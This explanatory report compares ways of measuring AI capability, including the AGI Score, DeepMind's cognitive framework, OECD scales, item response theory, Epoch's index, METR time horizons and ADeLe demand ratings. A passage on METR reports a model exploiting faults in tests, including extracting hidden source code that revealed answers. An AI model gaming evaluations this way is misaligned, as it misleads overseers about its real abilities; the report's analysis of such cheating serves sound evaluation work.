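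"A Definition of AGI" also distinguishes AGI from other kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, such as systems that can engineer a pandemic or do almost all work better and more cheaply than people. These are not steps on a ladder, because a system could design a dangerous virus while its AGI Score was still low.

### A high total with an ability missing

Because the AGI Score is a sum, a system that completely lacks one ability loses only 10 points. The researchers give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage. It would have "a form of 'amnesia'" that severely limited what it could do. It might write an excellent report on Monday and not remember the client, the report or the corrections on Tuesday.

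GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on this component. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that developers freeze such models after training, so the models cannot learn anything lasting from users. Khoja also co-authored the definition.

Adding up the points treats abilities as substitutes, so that more skill with images can make up for less memory. But the researchers compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest parts. If the comparison holds, the total is a poor guide to what an incomplete system can do. They acknowledge that it could mislead, say they provide it for convenience, and recommend publishing the ten separate scores too.

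The problem disappears only at 100%, which requires full marks on every component. Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could score above 95% with just over half marks on memory storage and full marks on every other component.

A system may also hide a weakness by relying on a strength. The researchers call this a "capability contortion". For example, a chatbot can seem to remember a long project if its user loads the earlier documents into its context window, the text it can work with at one time. This uses working memory in place of long-term memory. It takes a lot of computation, and the researchers argue that it fails when a task builds up context over days or weeks. Similarly, a model that often invents facts can use a search engine to look facts up, but that does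 not give it a memory of its own experience.

This makes some newer products hard to score. Suppose an agent saves notes to a file each evening and reads them the next morning, so it could pass a test that asks for yesterday's shopping list. A grader who looked only at the answers would give it points for memory storage, but one who regarded the notes as a contortion might give it none. The agent's total could then differ by up to 10 points between graders.

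The ten components also overlap. Khoja and Hiscott suggest that GPT-5 may have missed induction points because of poor vision, not poor reasoning. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of finding the missing piece of a visual pattern, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a description in words instead of the picture. An engineer also found that models did much worse on logic puzzles with larger grids, though the logic was the same.

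Vision also matters for working memory, where 4 of the 10 points are for visual tasks and GPT-5 earned only one of them. A single weakness can therefore lower several scores, and better vision could raise a system's total by much more than it raises the visual processing score. Because of this overlap, weighting the ten components equally does not give equal weight to ten separate abilities. The researchers acknowledge the overlap and say other weights could be reasonable.

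Khoja and Hiscott thought that ordinary engineering would close most of the gaps and that only memory storage needed a breakthrough. On part of SPACE, a benchmark of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% a year later. The human average was 88.9%. GPT-5 got none of the 4 points available for accuracy under memory retrieval because it invented facts, but Anthropic's models did this much less often.

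### Google DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues published their framework five months after the AGI Score. They object that existing efforts, including that one, neither cover the full breadth of human thinking nor compare AI with people rigorously enough. Their own list draws on neuroscience and cognitive science as well as psychological testing, and has ten faculties:

- Perception: taking in information from the surroundings
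- Generation: producing text, speech, movements or computer commands
- Attention: focusing on what matters
- Learning: gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching
- Memory: storing and retrieving information over time
- Reasoning: drawing valid conclusions
- Metacognition: knowing and managing one's own thinking
- Executive functions: planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches
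- Problem solving: finding solutions in a particular field
- Social cognition: understanding social situations and responding well to them

The last two are composites that use several of the others. Speed makes up a tenth of the AGI Score, but the researchers left it off this list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They want testers to measure it alongside every faculty instead.

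The method has three stages. In the first, testers give the system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should isolate particular abilities, come in several formats, and include some that are easy for people but hard for AI. They should also stay private so that models don't see the answers in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.

Next, a large sample of people do the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a US high-school diploma). The researchers want a wide range of people, but they set this minimum because they also want to predict how a system will perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people develop through schooling and in adulthood.

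Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. They also estimate the uncertainty, which can come from badly designed tasks, tests that measure something other than the intended ability, or a system giving different answers each time.

Burnell and colleagues illustrate the result with three invented systems. The first is below the human median on some of the ten faculties and would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. The second is above the median on all ten, and they describe it as matching at least half of the sample. The third is at or above the 99th percentile on all ten and matches almost anyone. They chose the 99th percentile over the best score in the sample because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

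The description of the middle system is true of each faculty separately but not necessarily of all ten together. Suppose half of the people in a sample are good at reasoning but poor at social cognition, and the other half are the reverse. A system with middling scores on both would outperform half the sample at reasoning and half at social cognition. But everyone in the sample would beat it at one or the other, so it would not outperform anyone at both.

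The description of the strongest system is more reliable. If at most 1% of people beat it on any given faculty, then at most 10% beat it on at least one of the ten, so it does at least as well as the other 90% or more on every faculty.

Burnell and colleagues have proposed the framework but have not used it to score a real system. They judged existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many are public and partly because few cover metacognition, attention, learning or social cognition. To help fill the gaps, they opened a competition with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests. Entrants had a month to design tests for those four faculties or for executive functions.

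One of the winning entries was Turn Bench, a set of simple games for testing executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* (zxsimon), written by one of its two designers, describes a farming game in which the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. The goal changes partway through. In one game, Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake but kept building.

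All five people who tried the games found them easy, so the games do expose a weakness in some models. But five testers are far too few for the percentiles the framework requires. zxsimon adds that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and has not been shown to give stable results when the wording changes.

One of the competition's four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, according to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*. The article also reports that users of the forum Hacker News complained that another winning entry was obviously AI-generated. The competition produced tests that could form part of a suite, but no complete profile of any system.

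### The OECD's five-level scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, wanted a scheme that officials could understand without interpreting benchmark results. Its AI Capability Indicators, released in a trial version in 2025, are nine separate ladders with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

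A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them. The core group used test results where it could and its own judgement where good tests did not exist, as for creativity and social interaction. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these ratings, which describe the best AI of November 2024.

| Ability | Level | Part of the experts' reasoning |
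|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models have wide knowledge and work in many languages, but reason unreliably and invent facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | Chatbots remember past exchanges well but have limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Specialised programs excel at narrow problems, while language models are too unreliable on wider ones |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program, found surprising strategies |
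| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models can adjust their approach but struggle to evaluate their own knowledge |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models apply stored knowledge to new cases but do not keep learning from the world |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance, but not large ones |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms work well in highly controlled factories |
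| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots handle set tasks but not multi-step ones |

The table profiles the whole field rather than one machine. AI's level 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, although the experts considered language models typical of level 2. No system in 2024 had all nine ratings, since AlphaZero can't hold a conversation and a chatbot can't handle physical objects. A field-wide profile is useful to an official who wants to know what AI of any kind can do. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* also suggests level 5 on every scale as a possible benchmark for AGI, but nine specialised systems could together meet that standard without any of them being general.

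Two systems at the same level may also have little in common. The experts put both GPT-4o and AIBO, Sony's robot dog, at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o has much better social memory and problem-solving, while AIBO has a body and a basic sense of identity.

The designers put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what it had not on the upper ones, so the ratings were bound to fall near the middle. A rating of level 2 or 3 therefore doesn't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability. A low level can even include superhuman performance. Some planning programs far outperform people at logistics but are at level 2 for problem solving because they handle a narrow range of problems.

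The same level on two scales does not mean equal progress either. The designers expected AI to stop inventing facts at level 5 of the knowledge scale, but put the critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. The OECD acknowledges that it may need to reconcile such differences. It also has not settled its rule for awarding a level. The overview requires AI to show "most aspects" of a level reliably, and language models reached level 3 for language on that basis, but the chapter on methods refers to all aspects.

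The ratings are now two years old. The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026 but does not appear to have published new levels. Instead, a paper by the OECD (2026) extends the use of the scales by comparing AI's levels with those that different occupations require. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, a smaller gap means an occupation is more exposed to AI. Separate scores for each ability are useful for this comparison because some jobs are most exposed to language systems and others to robots.

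### Adding up the scores or keeping them apart

| | AGI Score | Google DeepMind's framework | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| What receives the rating | One model | One system, including its built-in tools | The best AI for each ability |
| Human standard | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | A sample of adults with upper secondary education | Full human ability, with comparisons to average people on some scales and experts on others |
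| Result for each ability | 0 to 10 points | Percentage of people outperformed | Level 1 to 5 |
| Overall result | Sum of the points | None | None |

All three schemes combine results at some stage. Burnell and colleagues suggest getting one number for each faculty by either pooling the task results or using item response theory, a statistical model that estimates ability and difficulty together. The OECD's experts use their judgement to combine evidence when they decide whether AI has "most aspects" of a level.

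The schemes are closer on what full human-level generality requires. An AGI Score of 100% requires full marks on all ten components, and the OECD's possible benchmark requires level 5 on all nine scales. Burnell and colleagues set no formal threshold, but they say a system that lags behind people on even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. The schemes differ in how they describe systems that fall short, as every system scored so far does.

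For those systems, a total makes progress easy to follow, and the rise from 27% to 57% is easier to remember than ten pairs of numbers. An average of the OECD's levels, which would be 2.4 for 2024, would have no clear meaning, because the levels are ordinal and a level on one scale does not correspond to the same level on another.

### Do human categories fit machines?

All three schemes divide intelligence in ways that suit people but may not suit machines. This objection is especially serious for the AGI Score because it draws on factor analysis, which groups abilities by how they vary from person to person. A machine may be strong in one ability and weak in another that usually accompanies it in people.

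GPT-5 scored 9 out of 10 for general knowledge and zero for storing memories, because it gained its knowledge during training and could not add to it afterwards. Psychologists would rarely, if ever, see that combination in a healthy adult, since people acquire knowledge by storing new information.

zxsimon doubts that language models have "cognitive abilities" at all, while accepting that they are intelligent. Human and machine intelligence look similar from the outside, on this view, but the resemblance breaks down once one looks at how they work. Researchers may need new terms for what machines do.

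Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think it likely that some aspects of human thinking do not matter for machines, and that machines will develop abilities people lack. Some machines already perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The researchers call their list a starting point and expect to revise it. They also reply that they test what a system can do, not how it does it, so they count any system that keeps track of information reliably as having a good memory. Unlike the AGI Score, they do not divide memory into short-term and long-term, because that division reflects how human brains work.

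*A Definition of AGI* instead asks whether a system has the underlying abilities that people have, because one that relies on workarounds may fail when a task changes. It treats the very uneven scores as a finding, not as a sign that the categories are wrong, and argues that workarounds can mislead people into thinking that intelligence is too uneven to study systematically. The OECD defends the use of human abilities on more practical grounds. These abilities change little over time and are familiar to policymakers, so they provide a stable standard while AI changes quickly.

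These replies are convincing if the aim is to find out whether AI can do what people can do, because a list of human abilities is then the right one to use, even if a machine's own strengths and weaknesses would suggest a different list. The replies are weaker if the aim is to predict how a system will perform at work. zxsimon points out that decades of research connect people's test results with professional success, but that little such evidence exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long projects, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with complicated dealings with people, but they agree that researchers still have to test this.

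## Ability and difficulty on one scale: item response theory

A test score depends on both the test-taker's ability and the difficulty of the questions. A system that gets 80% on a primary-school arithmetic test may be worse at mathematics than one that gets 30% on an olympiad paper. Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, separates ability from difficulty by estimating both together on a single scale. This lets examiners compare students who sat different exams, and researchers now use it to compare AI systems tested on different benchmarks.

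### The two-parameter model

In IRT, each question or task is an "item". A common version of the theory gives the probability *P* that a test-taker succeeds on an item as

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination, *a*, determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. The model is called "two-parameter" because it describes each item with *a* and *b*.

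A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Suppose a test-taker has an ability of 1, and every item has a discrimination of 1. The chance of success is 73% on an item of difficulty 0 and 27% on an item of difficulty 2. If both items had a discrimination of 2, the chances would be 88% and 12%.

Researchers estimate abilities, difficulties and discriminations by finding the values that best fit a record of who succeeded on which items.

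An item is most useful for measuring test-takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. Almost every adult can add 2 and 3, so a correct answer does little to distinguish a good mathematician from a poor one. Psychologists plot this as an item information curve, which shows how precisely an item measures a trait at different levels of that trait, according to a comment on the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor*. For the same reason, a benchmark goes out of date once every leading system scores near 100%, because it can no longer separate them.

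### Choosing the zero and the unit

The formula uses ability and difficulty only through the product *a*(*θ* − *b*). Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves this product unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by 10 while dividing every discrimination by 10. The test-taker above could have an ability of 110 and face items of difficulty 100 and 120, each with a discrimination of 0.1, and the chances of success would still be 73% and 27%.

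Any test result fits both sets of numbers equally well, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. This makes ability what Stevens called an interval scale, on which we can compare the gaps between abilities but not their ratios.

Even the statements about gaps depend on the chosen shape of the curve. A researcher could replace each ability *θ* with exp(*θ*) and each difficulty *b* with exp(*b*). If all discriminations are 1, the chance of success is then the new ability divided by the sum of the new ability and the new difficulty. Every prediction stays the same, but abilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become 1, 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so steps that were equal are now each larger than the last.

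On the usual scale, each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a given item (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, which is about 2.7 when the discrimination is 1. This is a convenient definition of an equal gain in ability, but it does not follow from the data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses this approach to combine 41 benchmarks into one measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*. The underlying method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). No system needs to be tested on every benchmark, as long as different systems' sets of benchmarks overlap.

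A small invented example shows how this works. Two systems have each taken two of three benchmarks, all with a discrimination of 1.

| | Early benchmark | Middle benchmark | Late benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 50% | 27% | Not tested |
| Newer system | Not tested | 73% | 50% |

If the older system's ability is set to 0, its 50% score on the early benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 0, and its 27% on the middle benchmark puts that one at 1. The newer system scored 73% on the middle benchmark, so its ability is one unit above that benchmark's difficulty, or 2. Its 50% on the late benchmark puts that benchmark's difficulty at 2 as well. The late benchmark is therefore two units harder than the early one, although neither system took both. The model also predicts that the newer system would score 88% on the early benchmark.

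Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, an explanation for general readers, compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, which can rate both players and puzzles. Real results are noisy, and benchmarks differ in discrimination, which Epoch calls "slope". According to its *Methodology*, Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each system a range of plausible scores. Epoch includes a system only if at least four of its benchmark scores, adjusted to a common scale, are between 10% and 90%.

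Epoch fixes the scale's zero and unit by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Those two scores have no margin of error because they define the scale, which has no maximum.

The same gain in ability can raise a model's score by different amounts on different benchmarks. Epoch compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope, so scores on it rise faster as ability increases near that level.

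| System's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A system needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November. The previous high was 169, for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's expected score on a benchmark of difficulty 169 would be 50%. Fable 5.2's expected score on the same benchmark would be 60% if the benchmark had WeirdML's slope and 74% if it had ARC-AGI's.

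Astra's score has varied. Lee's Epoch article, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts it at 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, so a system's score can change even if its own results have not. Astra's two scores differ by more than its lead over Fable 5.1, so it is safest to compare scores from the same calculation.

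### Equal gaps in points

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the scale as linear and suggests that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. The two rises are equal in terms of odds. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, any ten-point rise multiplies the expected odds of success by about 8.

The two rises may still differ in practical effect. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures how long a task an AI system can complete. If that relationship held, one five-point gain might take a system from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks, and the next might take it from two hours to four, adding twice as many hours.

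Claims about the speed of progress rely on equal gaps too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the faster progress METR found at Anthropic also appears on the ECI, at about twice the earlier pace. On the exponential version of an ability scale, steady progress would look like acceleration, because each step would be larger than the last. "Twice as fast" therefore describes gains in the odds of success on Epoch's benchmarks, and not necessarily growth in the systems' usefulness or any other measure of them.

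### METR's time horizon

A two-hour task is easier for most people to understand than a score of 174 on an unfamiliar scale, and METR measures systems by task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's time horizon as the length of task that the system would complete with a given probability, where length is the time a human expert takes. This is different from how long the system itself works, because AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

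METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that a few very slow attempts affect less. For 29% of the tasks it relies on an expert's value instead, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. It then has each AI system try each task several times and fits the curve

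ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

where *t* is the time the task takes people and ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, *α* reflects the system's ability, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

This is the two-parameter model in another form, with discrimination *β*, difficulty log₂ *t* and ability *α*/*β*. METR gets each task's difficulty from how long people take to complete it, whereas Epoch estimates difficulty from the AI systems' own results.

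At a 50% chance of success, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so the 50% horizon is the task length at which log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*. At 80%, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by 1.39/*β* doublings. If *β* is small, success falls slowly as tasks get longer, and a user who wants greater reliability must choose much shorter tasks.

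METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The first is about 5.5 times the second, or 2.45 doublings. Dividing 1.39, the log-odds of 80% success, by 2.45 gives a slope of 0.57.

The Huxiu article *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) gives GPT-6 Astra horizons of 12 hours at 50% reliability and 70 minutes at 80%. These are 3.36 doublings apart, so the slope is about 0.41 per doubling. Extending the same curve gives horizons of about 18 minutes at 90% and about 19 seconds at 99%.

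The example shows the arithmetic, but the figures may not be Astra's. Twelve hours was also METR's corrected 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the update found Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, which is more than three times as long as 12 hours.

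The 19-second figure is doubtful for another reason. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The results would also be very sensitive to a few faulty tasks and to choices of method.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% horizon therefore does not mean that a system has an even chance of success on each task of that length. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system, which helps explain why success declines so gradually with length.

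### How far to trust the horizons

The same proportional increase in horizon can reflect different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems, estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curves also predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. They dispute that each doubling of the horizon represents the same gain in ability, but not that horizons have grown exponentially.

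The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every system's horizon is too short by that factor and the growth rate is unaffected. An error that grew with task length could distort the trend. That might happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

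Cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its 50% horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
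|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR's standard practice is to count them as failures, but it did not consider any of the three results a robust measurement. It had warned in May that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Longer tasks can extend the range, but METR acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that changing the pool of tasks also slightly changes the quantity it is estimating.

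### Three assumptions and how AI breaks them

The two-parameter model assumes that one kind of ability explains success on every item, which is only roughly true of AI systems. Benchmark scores do tend to rise together, though Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, finds signs in small samples that this pattern has weakened. A single score can also hide differences between fields. In Lee's scores, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 on the overall index and has a record 170 on a separate mathematics index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on the software engineering index. The overall ranking would mislead a company choosing a model to write software. Epoch also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

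The model also assumes that items are independent given ability, meaning that once a system's ability is known, its success on one item does not help predict its success on another. But METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of related tasks, and a system that can do one task in a family is more likely to be able to do the others. Repeated attempts are also related. If a system always fails a particular task, its sixth failure adds little to the first five. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" for these data, though they note that the success curves could still be right. The greater danger is that a researcher who treats related results as separate evidence will report too narrow a margin of error. METR reduces this problem by giving less weight to large families.

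Finally, each item must have the same difficulty and discrimination for every test-taker. Training can break this assumption. Suppose two systems both have an ability of 1 and take a benchmark of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Both should score 73%. If one developer has trained its system on the answers, that system might score 95%, which would imply an ability of about 3. Epoch acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and that its index may then overestimate their systems. Including many benchmarks limits the error from any one of them, but the index may still overestimate a system whose developer optimised for most of them.

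The time horizon also requires the assumption that human time indicates difficulty for AI systems in a similar way across all kinds of work. METR does not expect this to hold outside its suite. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons differed, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI agents do worse on messier tasks. The people whose times it uses are like new employees who do not know the project, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that a system can do an experienced employee's daily work.

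### Models with several abilities

Multidimensional IRT drops the assumption of a single ability. With two abilities, the log-odds of success could be

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*

where *θ*₁ might be ability in mathematics and *θ*₂ ability in programming. The discriminations *a*₁ and *a*₂ show how much the item depends on each, and a larger *d* makes it harder.

Suppose an invented system, Elm, has an ability of 2 in mathematics and 0 in programming, and another, Oak, has the reverse. On a mathematics item with *a*₁ = 1, *a*₂ = 0 and *d* = 1, Elm has a 73% chance of success and Oak has 27%. On an equally hard programming item, the chances are swapped. A model with two abilities predicts these chances correctly, but a model with one would give both systems the same score and wrongly predict 50% for each of them on both items.

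Adding more abilities to the model can also account for some of the dependence between items. If several tasks are related because they all require good vision, a separate ability for vision can account for what they have in common. Extra abilities can also help with items that are easy for people but hard for AI systems, if those items draw on an ability in which people are stronger. But if a system cheated or saw the answers in training, a correct answer no longer indicates the ability that the item was meant to test, so extra abilities do not reveal either problem.

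Like the AGI Score, the formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. For an item with *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 0.5 and *d* = 1, Elm and a system with an ability of 4 in mathematics and −2 in programming both have a 50% chance of success. If the task needs both skills, as writing a program to check a proof would, 50% may be far too high for the second system. Other versions of the model can require both abilities, but the researcher must decide which version suits each task.

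Estimating more abilities requires more data, and four informative benchmark scores are little basis for estimating four separate abilities of a system. With several abilities, researchers also have to choose by convention what each one means, just as they choose its zero and unit. One researcher could describe Elm and Oak by their skill in mathematics and in programming, while another could use their overall skill and how much better they are at mathematics than at programming, and both would make exactly the same predictions. To decide what each ability should represent, researchers need information from outside the scores, such as ratings of what each task demands.

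## Rating what tasks demand: the ADeLe scales

Item response theory estimates a question's difficulty from the results of the systems that took it. The estimate can change when other systems take the question, and a question that no system has tried has no estimate. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to set difficulty before any system is tested. They wrote a rubric (a scoring guide) for each of 18 abilities, and a language model uses the rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question requires. They call these ratings demand levels, and their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". The OECD's scales also describe levels in words, but experts use them to rate AI, not individual questions. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper under the same title in April 2026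 (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

### Eighteen rubrics

Eleven of the rubrics cover general abilities, such as understanding text, reasoning logically, recognising which information matters and working out what other people believe. Another five cover knowledge of the natural, applied, formal and social sciences and of everyday life.

The last two scales cover features that make a question harder without requiring more of any other ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, where a model could have memorised it. Volume is how long the task takes. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one, because there are more chances to make a mistake, but they need no more mathematical skill. The researchers also record each question's "unguessability", the chance that a guess would be wrong,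 which is 75% for a question with four options.

Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+ and gives three example questions per level. The levels in the knowledge rubrics correspond roughly to stages of education. The researchers also use a rule of thumb about how many people could answer a question.

| Level | Knowledge required | People who could answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | None | |
| 1. Very low | Elementary school | Nearly everyone |
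| 2. Low | Middle school | 1 in 10 |
| 3. Intermediate | High school | 1 in 100 |
| 4. High | Undergraduate | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5+. Very high | Graduate | 1 in 10,000 or fewer |

Suppose a question asks why hospitals give O-negative blood in an emergency when they don't know the patient's blood group. They do so because red blood cells carry markers that a patient's immune system may attack, and O-negative cells lack the most important ones. Pupils may learn in elementary school that the heart pumps blood and in middle school that blood groups exist, but neither fact is enough to answer the question. High-school biology covers the markers, so the question is at level 3 for natural science. A question about patients with the very rare Bombay blood group, who cannot safely receive even O-negative blood, would probably be at level 4. Both questions are at level 0 for quantitative reasoning. But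 medicine counts as an applied science, so the annotator must also decide how much applied-science knowledge they require.

The general definition uses the size of the sample one would need to be at least 95% sure of finding someone who can answer. At level *l* it is 10*ˡ* people. If 1% of people can answer a question, a random group of 100 has a 63% chance of including one of them, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to, so the question is at level 3. (Zhou and colleagues define the level as the highest *l* that meets this condition, but larger groups always do better, so they presumably mean the lowest.)

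### From demands to an ability score

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on each ability. It received the rubric, reasoned step by step and gave a score from 0 to 5. A question's 18 scores are its demand profile. A benchmark's demand profile shows how many of its questions are at each level of each ability.

To measure a model's ability in, say, natural science, the researchers plot its success rate against the level of science the questions demand. A question that requires little science might still require a lot of logic, so they leave out questions that rate higher on any other demand than on science. They then fit a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates. As in item response theory, the model's ability is the demand level at which it has a 50% chance of success, which they estimate from the area under the curve.

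After this filter for natural science, 3,785 of ADeLe's 16,108 questions remained for Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. The model answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability score was 4.3. If testers repeated each of the 699 level 5 questions another 500 times, the model's overall percentage would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay the same because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. The ability score also doesn't depend on other models' results.

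A model's scores for 18 abilities make up its ability profile, which researchers can compare with the demands of a benchmark. The researchers do this for a small reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. The small model scores 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming new concepts. The demands of four reasoning benchmarks explain its seemingly contradictory results on them.

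| Benchmark | Correct answers | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Typically 2, 1 and 0 on the three reasoning scales |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more knowledge of natural and applied science |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around 4, and sometimes 5, for reasoning |

The profiles can also be used to predict how a change in ability would affect performance. If the model's quantitative reasoning fell to level 3, the model should still do well on GSM8K, but at level 1 it should do much worse. Studies that disagree about whether language models can reason may simply have used questions that demanded different levels of reasoning.

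### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues built ADeLe from 20 benchmarks containing 63 tasks, mainly from AI conferences in 2024. They left out benchmarks where GPT-4-level models already scored above 75%, and removed questions that seemed faulty, ambiguous or hard to mark. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The share of questions answered correctly ranged from 10% for OpenAI's Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

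Larger models had higher knowledge scores, though the gain between the two largest models in a family was small. Reasoning models such as o1 did better at logic, mathematics, recognising relevant information and understanding other minds. The finding about other minds is based on only about 300 questions.

The researchers tested whether demand levels could predict which questions a model would get right. For each model, they trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, on the demand levels and unguessability of questions the model had already tried. They compared this forest with another that used the average meaning of a question's words, and with a small language model trained to predict success from the full text.

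The table gives the chance that each method rates a question the model got right as more promising than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand levels | Word meanings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
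| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
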